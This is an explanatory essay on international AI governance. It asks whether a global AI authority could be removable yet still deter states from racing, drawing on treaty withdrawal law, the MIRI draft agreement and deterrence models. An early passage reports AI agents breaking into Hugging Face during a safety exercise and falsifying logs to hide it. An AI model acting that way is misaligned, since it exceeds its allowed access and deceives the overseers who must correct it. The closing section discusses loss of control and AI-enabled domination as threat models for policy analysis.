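# Can a global AI authority be removable and still deter states from racing?

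## What a global AI authority would do and why its removal is an issue

A global AI authority is an international body with power to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in its member states and, in some proposals, outside them. None exists as of December 2026. Its advocates want it to stop a race in which states or firms hurry to build advanced AI because each fears that another will build it first. The proposals vary widely in how much power they would give the authority. Under the stronger ones, removing the authority could be a problem as well as setting it up, because a body able to halt a powerful state may also be able to resist the states that created it.

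Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized AI chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Superintelligence, as researchers usually use the word, is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. It remains hypothetical, but the leading companies are openly trying to build it, as Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* and many other essays point out. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would from then on call all AI "super intelligence", as The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* notes, and American officials now also use "SI" for systems that already exist.

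Events in 2026 made the subject more pressing. In July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to conceal it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A month earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic, another leading developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A national government can therefore already halt a developer on its own soil, but nobody can give the same order to a state.

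### Why states and firms race

The race is a collective-action problem because each participant acts sensibly given its own situation, yet together they produce an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached. Suppose that two states can each slow down or race. Both would rather both slow down than both race, since in a joint slowdown neither state loses its position and both have time to make their systems safe. They may still differ in how much they want to win. In the illustrative numbers below, a higher number means that the state likes the outcome more.

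| Outcome | Value to a cautious state | Value to an ambitious state |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races while the other slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down while the other races | 0 | 0 |

The cautious state likes joint restraint best, but it may race anyway. If it believes the other side will race with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4(1 − *p*) to it and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so slowing down is better only while *p* is below one third. Two cautious states can therefore frighten each other into a race that neither wants. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Good information does much to solve it, because an inspector who can show each side that the other has stopped lowers *p*.

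The ambitious state, by contrast, does better by racing whatever the value of *p*, because racing is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* and holding back is worth only 4(1 − *p*). This is the prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring the state that its rival will hold back does not change its choice. To deter it, someone has to penalize racing or make it likely to fail.

Public statements give some support to both pictures. In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke as a cautious racer would. He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and called a roughly 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade unacceptable, The Indian Express reports. Not all executives share his view, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* contrasts figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, who have urged a slowdown, with the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who want to press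 ahead at full speed. The ambitious motive is clearer between governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. Both a leader afraid of losing its lead and a follower that expects to overtake it have reasons to refuse a freeze.

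An agreement among only a few states gives an advantage to those that stay out. If three of ten states racing to develop AI slow down, the other seven lose nothing and become more likely to win. The three know this in advance, so each will want the outsiders to be bound before it commits. This is why many proposals extend to non-members, and why a treaty cannot solve the problem while the leading AI powers stay out of it.

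### Three grades of authority

The mildest kind of authority inspects and reports. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched a proposal of this kind at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The comparison fits the institution's limits as well as its powers. IAEA inspectors check nuclear sites and the agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but governments decide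 what happens next. An inspectorate can therefore calm cautious states but has no means of its own to stop an ambitious one.

A stronger authority would control compute. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialized chips, so an authority that decides where those chips go and what they may run can stop a project before it succeeds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has drafted an international agreement that would place large stocks of AI chips under monitoring and let parties withdraw. The United States already restricts access to compute unilaterally. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and in mid-November the US Commerce Department extended the limits to overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. These restrictions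 do not limit the American side of the race, whereas an international authority would have to limit both sides.

The most far-reaching proposals would have one international body develop frontier AI and ban everyone else from doing so. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a body in 2023, called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every domain). Its member states would enforce a worldwide moratorium on all other advanced AI development and share the benefits among themselves. In principle, this monopoly would eliminate the competitors and hold the prize they were racing for. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside the question of how states would come to accept the moratorium.

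Some designs avoid creating a strong central body at all; one of them, multi-sovereign deterrence, leaves the means of enforcement with several states.

### Two opposite fears

One fear is that the authority could become a permanent tyranny. In an economy that runs on AI, whoever decides who may use large amounts of compute also decides which states prosper and which can defend themselves. Officials with that power might use it to favour their friends, silence critics or stay in office. Unlike a national dictatorship, a worldwide authority would have no neighbours to shelter exiles and no rivals that might outlast it. If it also held the most capable AI systems, its subjects might never gain the strength to overthrow it, and a mistake made at its founding could last indefinitely. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that the heads of OpenAI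 and Anthropic raised a more general form of this concern in September, when they told the UN Security Council that no single nation or actor should dominate AI development, although they also asked for more international cooperation.

The other fear is that the authority will stop nobody. If a state can leave as soon as the rules harm its interests, the rules will restrain only states that had no wish to break them. A defector is a state that develops AI beyond the agreed limit, whether secretly, openly or after withdrawing. It would need only to give notice and carry on. Other members will foresee this and keep their engineers and chips ready, so they will continue to race while still in the agreement.

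How serious each fear is depends on the type of authority. It is hard to imagine an inspectorate ruling the world, because a state can end its influence by refusing to admit its inspectors, but that also makes it easy to imagine a state ignoring it. It is easier to imagine a sole developer of frontier AI ruling the world, and harder to imagine a state ignoring it. A body that controls compute lies somewhere between the two, and how serious each fear is in its case depends largely on who physically holds the chips.

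### Where matters stand in December 2026

The United States, whose firms lead the field, rejects the idea of a global AI authority. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September that Washington "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak, and advised other governments to pass their own laws. Trump repeated the position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. He conceded that the technology had some bad elements that called for care, but said that his government opposed any globalist regulation and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

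At home, the administration has relied on promises. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on internal controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former US government negotiator of binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls, and that they use "will" only when committing to meet regularly. Nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial reasons to keep advancing frontier AI. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but he too describes it as voluntary and as a path to self-regulation.

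After a summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. These steps may lower the risk of a misunderstanding, but they do not limit what either country may build. The chip dispute also continued. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough and reported that Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the latest American curbs. McGuire thinks the modest September results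 may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

Calls for something larger come mainly from governments outside this pair. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal creates no agency and binds nobody, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists the United States, China, Britain and France among the countries that did not sign. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he went further and urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He is stepping down after a decade, so the work will fall to his successor. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for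 the November 2027 summit of the G20 group of large economies. Its four principles, set out in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, cover human control, transparency, independent assessment and public benefit. Burnham warned that waiting until that summit would be too slow.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argued in September for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintained that developers can work under constraints that outsiders verify and audit. If they are right, an inspectorate could check whether developers comply with those constraints, but someone would still have to act on any violation it found. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, speaking for the Future of Life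 Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to license developers, halt the most dangerous work and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. These measures could be enforced, but by national governments rather than a global authority.

None of these initiatives creates an authority that could halt a state, and few observers expect one soon. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. This is a reason to examine the designs beforehand, since governments in a hurry might accept a body without asking how they could end it. An authority would most need to restrain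 the United States and China, and it could hardly come into being without their consent. This raises the question of whether the states that could remove the authority are the same ones it must deter.

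## What it means for an authority to be removable

Removability is the practical ability of a specified group of states to leave, dissolve, replace or overthrow the authority. Anyone who calls an authority removable therefore has to name the states that could remove it. If the United States and China could abolish an authority together but Brazil could not leave it, the authority would be removable for those two governments but not for Brazil.

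The ability also has to be practical, because a state may have a legal right to leave and find that using it changes nothing. Effective exit means leaving and regaining both the freedom and the means to do what the authority had forbidden. The table compares effective exit with four other things people may mean when they call an international body removable.

| Sense | Who can do it | How long it takes | What it costs | What the leaver can do afterwards |
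|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal withdrawal | One member, if the treaty permits it | The notice period, often between three months and two years | The benefits of membership, and perhaps sanctions | Ignore the treaty's rules, as far as other states tolerate it |
| Effective exit | A member that keeps or can rebuild its chips, data centres and staff | The notice period plus any rebuilding | Lost trade and possibly an attack | Build what the authority had forbidden |
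| Dissolution or amendment by agreement | All members, or the few whose consent the treaty requires | As long as the negotiations last | Concessions to reluctant members | The same as every other former member, rivals included |
| Lapse at the end of a term | Any state whose consent an extension requires | Until a date fixed in advance | Little, for a state that wants the treaty to end | The same as every other former member |
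| Overthrow by force | States strong enough to defeat the authority and its supporters | Nobody can know beforehand | A war | Whatever the winners can secure |

A treaty between two states ends when either withdraws, but an institution with many members survives a single departure, and the state that left then has to deal with it as an outsider. Members can also replace one institution with another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whose institutional structure the World Trade Organization replaced after a 1994 agreement.

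If an authority lapses by default, the states that want it to continue must reach agreement. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments used the extension, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* notes, without either government having to withdraw.

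States don't need a treaty clause to overthrow the authority. Whether they could do so depends on how many troops, chips and AI systems it holds itself, and how many it borrows from members who could take them back.

### The law where a treaty is silent

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules on how states may leave agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines three relevant articles of the convention in a study of how a limit on AI training might end.

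Article 54 permits withdrawal as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. The UN Charter is the best-known treaty without an exit clause.

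Under Article 62, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks a change would probably qualify if it gave a state outside the agreement a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. This is doubtful, because other members could reply that everyone had foreseen the change. Anyone negotiating an AI agreement would worry about outsiders from the start, and the MIRI draft includes many measures against them.

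Leaving out an exit clause therefore makes lawful departure hard but not impossible. A state with enough power may also leave unlawfully and accept the consequences.

### Extraordinary events and notice periods

Many arms control treaties contain nearly the same exit clause, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The departing state has to give its reasons, but it judges for itself whether they justify leaving and doesn't need approval from a court or a vote of the other members.

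Iran's debate about leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows how states use its withdrawal clause. Lawmakers introduced a withdrawal bill in March 2026 and cited the clause, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. The "extraordinary events" they gave as grounds were American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites, which the treaty had failed to prevent. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal. Iran remains a member for now and officially does not seek nuclear weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

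Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* reports that leaving would free Iran from the treaty's restrictions and routine inspections after three months. But leaving would not repair the damaged sites or protect them from another attack. Iran could therefore withdraw legally soon, but whether it could exit in practice is much less certain.

The notice period determines how much warning the other members get. Four treaties that limited weapons or their spread handled it differently.

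| Treaty | Notice | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No reason needed, but no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for all five powers |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Six months | Extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
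| START (1991) | Six months | Extraordinary events | It ran its full 15 years |

A notice period protects the remaining members only if it is long enough for them to respond. Battleships took years to build, so two years' notice gave Japan's rivals time to start building their own. Three months gives far less protection against a state that acquired reactors, material and trained staff while it was a member, because most of its work is done before it gives notice. An AI agreement would have the same problem if members kept large data centres running for permitted uses, because a departing state could use them for forbidden training as soon as its notice period ended.

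The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty shows how broadly a state can read the withdrawal clause. President George W. Bush justified it by the need to defend against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and by the changed relationship with Moscow after the Soviet collapse. These changes were slow, but nobody could overrule his judgment that they were extraordinary.

### North Korea's disputed exit

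North Korea is the only state that has used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the period ended. In January 2003, it announced its withdrawal again, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, so it would be free of the treaty the next day.

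Other governments have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal took effect. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise it and that the United States regards North Korea as violating a treaty that still applies to it. But the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* lists North Korea among the five states outside the treaty. The subject was still contentious at the treaty's 2026 review conference, where Russia wanted to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons programme and South Korea objected, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The negotiators eventually removed every reference to North Korea, L'Orient Today reports.

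While the legal argument continued, North Korea left the treaty in practice. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions through Resolution 1718. The consequences were severe, but North Korea continued its weapons programme and still has the nuclear weapons the treaty had forbidden.

Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, on North Korea, as a precedent for acting against a state that has left an agreement. The precedent is narrower than they suggest, because the Security Council acted under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea as a UN member. The case shows that a state that leaves a treaty remains subject to its other obligations, not that the treaty itself can still bind it.

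### Withdrawal under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft gives every member the right to withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months, the member has to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves, which removes most of the reasons a state might have for withdrawing.

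A withdrawing state's main task during the notice year is to give up its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The state must either move this hardware out of its territory into approved custody or permanently disable it. Because the state is still a member during that year, refusing to surrender the chips would violate the agreement.

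A state that leaves remains subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence, any member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or, as a last resort, destroy the facilities by military force. The other members promise not to retaliate or treat such a measured action as aggression.

By the definitions above, this is legal withdrawal without effective exit. A state that leaves no longer has to pay dues or admit inspectors, and it keeps sets of chips below the threshold. But it loses its vote and its clusters, and without the clusters it can't run large AI services at home, as it could under supervision while it was a member. Under the MIRI draft, a state has to give up its clusters before it leaves, whereas a state that withdraws from the NPT keeps its reactors unless someone takes them.

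Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so resigning could not give a state the right to build it. They also hope that surrendering the chips will make force unnecessary, since other states have little reason to bomb a country that has shown it cannot build superintelligence. Their aim is hard to object to if one accepts their premise about the danger.

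One government may leave because it wants to race, and another because the authority's officials have begun to favour their friends or punish its allies. The article treats both the same way, so the second government would have to give up much of its technological strength just when it had most reason to fear the authority. The option of disabling the chips instead of handing them over helps a little, but the government would still leave weaker than it had been as a member.

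The legal basis for acting against a former member is also uncertain. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state outside it without that state's consent, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", so applying it to an AI project that might one day become dangerous would require a very broad reading of pre-emptive self-defence, which many governments reject.

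In practice, the article would bind weak states much more than strong ones. If the United States gave notice and kept its chips, it would violate the agreement, but anyone deciding whether to attack American data centres in response would hesitate. A small country could not count on that. The strongest members might therefore still be able to leave, whatever the text says.

### What changed between the two versions

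The earlier version of MIRI's draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later version is the paper by Scher and colleagues. Both have the same withdrawal terms, which require a state to give 12 months' notice, surrender chips and remain exposed to Protective Actions.

The larger change concerns amendment by agreement. In the earlier version, one third of the members must support considering an amendment, and a single objection defeats the amendment. That version also has an agency that answers to a conference of all members and to a 15-seat council, which can recall the agency's head by a two-thirds vote. In the later version, an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China governs the agreement and amends it by consensus. Other members may recommend changes, but the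 council does not have to adopt them.

The United States and China could therefore rewrite the later agreement, and presumably end it, without asking anyone else. This makes it much easier for them to remove, but the other members lose the veto they had over changes. The two countries would also have a say in withdrawals, because the council must approve where a departing state's chips go. A third country would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, and if one of those two left, its chief rival would supervise its departure.

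The drafters describe themselves in the earlier version as "not well-versed in international law" and call the text an illustration. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not readily find a past withdrawal clause that went as far as the surrender of chips. They want barriers to withdrawal because one departure could set off others, but they concede that North Korea left the NPT despite the penalties. They mention stronger mechanisms, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

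### The argument for four months

Finke recommends a plan with a fixed term, agreed conditions for relaxing the limits, and a withdrawal clause that requires only four months' notice. The notice is short because a country outside the agreement that had been far behind could obtain enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and start building the facilities to house them. Members would need to be free of the limit before that country overtook them, so the notice period should be no longer than the time it needs to build the facilities.

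To estimate that time, he assumes the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. His estimate is about four months, the fastest that such a facility has been built so far. He also mentions that the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, which would have given him the same notice period as MIRI.

Finke states that the result also assumes that construction does not become faster and that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in compute. Under the MIRI draft, members would track chips around the world and deny them to non-members. If that worked, Finke's outsider would never get its chips, and his reason for a short notice period would largely disappear.

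His calculation also considers only the departing state's interests. Notice gives the remaining members time to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare to resume their own work. If a facility can be built in four months, a member could announce its departure, start building the same day and open the facility as its obligations end. Finke's plan does not require a departing member to surrender any chips. If a four-month notice period suits a cautious state that fears an outsider, it would therefore suit an ambitious state just as well.

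If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would include no withdrawal clause. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversial withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is an awkward example because it allowed states to leave after about 14 years, and Japan did. It supports a minimum term more than a permanent commitment. Finke's condition would also remove the right to leave when an abusive authority would be most dangerous, since every state able to build frontier AI would already be inside it.

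### Why states want a way out

An exit clause works like insurance for a state that is unsure how an agreement will turn out. Suppose a government expects to gain 4 if the agreement works and to lose 12 if it fails and the government cannot leave. With a 30 per cent chance of failure, joining is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 12, or −0.8, so it stays out. If leaving would limit its loss to 2, joining would be worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2, or 2.2, and it would sign. But the clause also lets its partners leave, and if that makes the agreement more likely to fail, or makes success worth less, some of this benefit disappears.

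Finke adds that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A government that cannot lawfully withdraw may cheat in secret, but the option to give notice gives it a reason to leave openly, so other states can respond. He refers to a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau for a full discussion of withdrawal terms as an incentive to join. His proposed notice period of four months would fall at the 28th percentile of those in the 86 agreements they analysed, so it is fairly short but not unusual.

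It is harder to establish whether exit clauses bring in more members. The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, and the Biological Weapons Convention has 189. Both permit withdrawal on three months' notice. But the UN Charter has no exit clause, and the United Nations has 193 members. Simply comparing treaties would also mislead, because negotiators are likely to offer an exit where they expect governments to hesitate. Treaties with exit clauses could then have fewer members even if every clause had persuaded some states to join.

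The insurance argument does little to support the MIRI draft, because leaving would harm a state so much that the option would hardly reassure a hesitant government. Scher and colleagues instead offer members continued use of AI chips under supervision, while non-members lose access to them. A state might join on those terms without believing that it could ever leave. The terms would be least persuasive to the United States and China, which already have chips and whose consent the agreement needs first.

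## What it takes to deter a state that is racing

A state will keep to an agreed limit on AI only if racing looks worse to it than complying, and deterrence is the attempt to make it look worse. In Schaub's (2009) account, the state compares the expected value of complying with that of defying, so a threat can work by reducing what the state would gain from defiance or increasing what it would lose.

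### Punishment and denial

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, distinguished these two methods, which he called denial and punishment, in a 1959 monograph and again in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). In his Cold War examples, according to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, denial meant having the forces to keep an enemy from taking territory, and punishment meant threatening nuclear retaliation. In the more general wording of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, punishment threatens unacceptable harm after the fact, while denial convinces the adversary that it cannot succeed without losing more than success is worth.

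Sanctioning a state that has already built a forbidden AI system would be punishment, while withholding the chips a state needs to build one, or disabling its data centre halfway through training, would be denial.

Punishment usually does more damage than denial, sometimes far more, but the threat of it is less credible. A government that punishes a nuclear power risks retaliation, so it may hesitate, and the target knows this. The target can also calculate its losses from denial more easily. Yamashita takes this comparison from Snyder's monograph, along with Snyder's warning that nobody can separate the two functions completely. A missile strike on a half-finished data centre, for example, stops the project and also destroys an expensive asset.

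Denial can also help after deterrence has failed. If a state races despite a threat to cut off its chips, the cut-off may still prevent it from finishing, whereas sanctions will hurt it but may not stop it.

A race for decisive advantage weakens the threat of punishment in particular. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the claim that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Nobody knows whether AI will give a state this much power. But if a government believes it will, a threat to punish the winner no longer deters it, because the winner could disarm whoever tried. Nuclear deterrence does not have this problem as long as the victim of a first strike keeps enough weapons to hit back.

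Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state, and the state keeps the prize even if others punish it afterwards. If it expects a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty has to exceed 200 to deter it. If winning puts the state beyond punishment, the chance is zero and no penalty is large enough. Sanctions that begin as soon as others detect the project would still hurt, but only until the project succeeds. A government that expects to dominate the world afterwards may accept a year or two of sanctions.

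### How likely interception must be

To deter such a state, someone must be likely to stop it before it succeeds. Let *G* be what the state gains if its project succeeds, *L* what it loses if someone stops the project, and *q* the probability that someone stops it in time. If keeping to the agreement counts as zero, racing is worth

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

and the threat deters the state when this is negative, or

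*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Yamashita credits Alexander George, another deterrence scholar, with a formula that rearranges to the same condition. George uses the probability of retaliation, whereas *q* here is the probability of intervention early enough to prevent success, since late retaliation would leave the state with what it raced for.

If the prize *G* is 100 and the loss *L* is 25, the chance of failure *q* must exceed 100/125, or 0.80, to deter a state. A state that sees a 75 per cent chance of failure would still race, because the prize is four times the loss.

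Several things have to go right before an authority can stop a project. It has to detect the violation, it has to be still standing and able to decide, and its action has to work. If the chances of detection and of effective action are both 0.95, together they give about 0.90. The chance that the authority is still standing and able to decide then determines the result:

- With a 5 per cent risk of removal or paralysis, *q* is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Racing is worth about −7, so the threat deters the state.
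- With a 15 per cent risk, *q* is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.77. Racing is worth about +4, so the state races.

The limit is a risk of about 11 per cent. Removability affects whether this condition is met, because if members might dissolve or abandon the authority during a crisis, a defecting state has some hope that nobody will stop it.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends mostly on the ratio of gain to loss. The table keeps the probabilities of detection and action at 0.95 each and changes only what the state stands to gain or lose.

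| Gain from success | Loss if stopped | *q* must exceed | Highest risk of removal or paralysis that still deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 200 | 25 | 0.89 | 1.5% |
| 400 | 25 | 0.94 | None, even if the authority is certain to survive |

An authority could therefore be quite easy to remove and still deter a state with moderate ambitions. Against a state that thinks AI will bring it lasting supremacy, even an authority that nobody could remove might fail, because a 5 per cent chance of failing to detect racing and a 5 per cent chance of failing to act on it are already too high. In the original example, the tolerable risk of removal rises to 18 per cent if the chances of detection and action are both 99 per cent, and falls to about 1 per cent if both are 90 per cent.

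A harsher penalty lowers the required *q* in the table, but it can also make the authority's members less likely to act. Threatening war with a nuclear power may raise *L* from 25 to 100, which lowers the required *q* to 0.50. If members would carry out that threat only four times in ten, *q* can be no higher than 0.40, and the state races. A smaller penalty that members would impose almost automatically may deter better.

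The state also chooses when to start. Suppose the authority is paralysed by quarrels among its members for one year in every twenty. A state that started at a random time would have a 5 per cent chance of finding the authority paralysed, but by waiting for a quarrel it can be certain that the authority will not act. Deterrence therefore depends on the authority's reliability at the worst moment a defector can recognise, which may be far below its average.

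Finally, *q* is the racing state's own estimate. An authority that would stop 95 projects out of 100 will not deter a government that believes it can hide its project. The authority would probably still stop the project, but only through a confrontation that might not have happened if the government had understood the threat better.

### Acting before breakout

Breakout time is the time a defector needs from the start of a violation to an AI system that nobody can stop any longer. Denial works only if

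detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time.

If breakout takes 12 months, an authority that needs four months to detect the project, two to decide and three to act finishes with three months to spare. If AI progress cuts breakout time to eight months, an authority working at the same speed finishes a month too late.

Nuclear inspectors can estimate breakout time from known quantities, such as the amount of enriched uranium a bomb requires. Nobody has a similar measure for AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's draft agreement, Scher (2025) compares continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. An AI authority therefore has to set its limit well below the suspected danger, so that it still has time to respond to a violation.

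Faster progress shortens the available time. Better algorithms let a defector reach the same capability with fewer chips or in fewer months. If AI systems also take over much of the research, each advance may speed up the next.

Algorithmic progress also makes detection harder. Scher notes that a single H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fairly large town and is hard to hide. Smaller sites are much harder to find. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, along with distributed training, in which many sites carry out one training run. They warn that a state could combine sites of around 5,000 chips for a large run, so inspectors might have to watch even relatively small data centres.

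Breakout time can shrink even if every member complies. If an agreement limits chips but researchers keep publishing better algorithms, a defector needs less computing power each year. This is why the MIRI draft would also restrict AI research. Scher considers that restriction one of the plan's weak points because it would be hard for other countries to verify.

AI may also help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival governments could have an AI system they both trust evaluate each other's models without revealing their secrets, if the technology develops favourably. This could help detect violations sooner, but governments would still have to agree on how to respond. Members could save time by authorising a response in advance, but they would lose the chance to stop a mistaken or abusive one. A state that withdraws lawfully has to give notice, so other members would not have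 to detect its exit, but they would still have to decide quickly what to do.

The timing condition also affects *q*. If a shorter breakout time lowers the chance of effective action from 0.95 to 0.85, the combined probability of detection and effective action is about 0.81. The authority could then tolerate less than a 1 per cent risk of removal or paralysis, instead of 11 per cent.

A sudden leap in AI capabilities could put the winner beyond punishment and also leave rivals the least time for denial. Katzke and Futerman point out that if capabilities improved gradually, rivals would see a decisive lead coming and could intervene long before it was complete, and the technology would probably spread to them anyway. A decisive advantage is therefore most plausible after a sudden leap.

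### The argument that little enforcement is necessary

Katzke and Futerman think states that understand the danger of racing would need little deterring. They direct their argument at people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. These people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and show that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

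Rivals that expected to lose their nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. If the developer lost control of a system able to defeat the world's armies, its own country would be defenseless against that system. Even if the developer kept control, the few people who commanded the system could dominate their own country, which could end liberal democracy in the United States.

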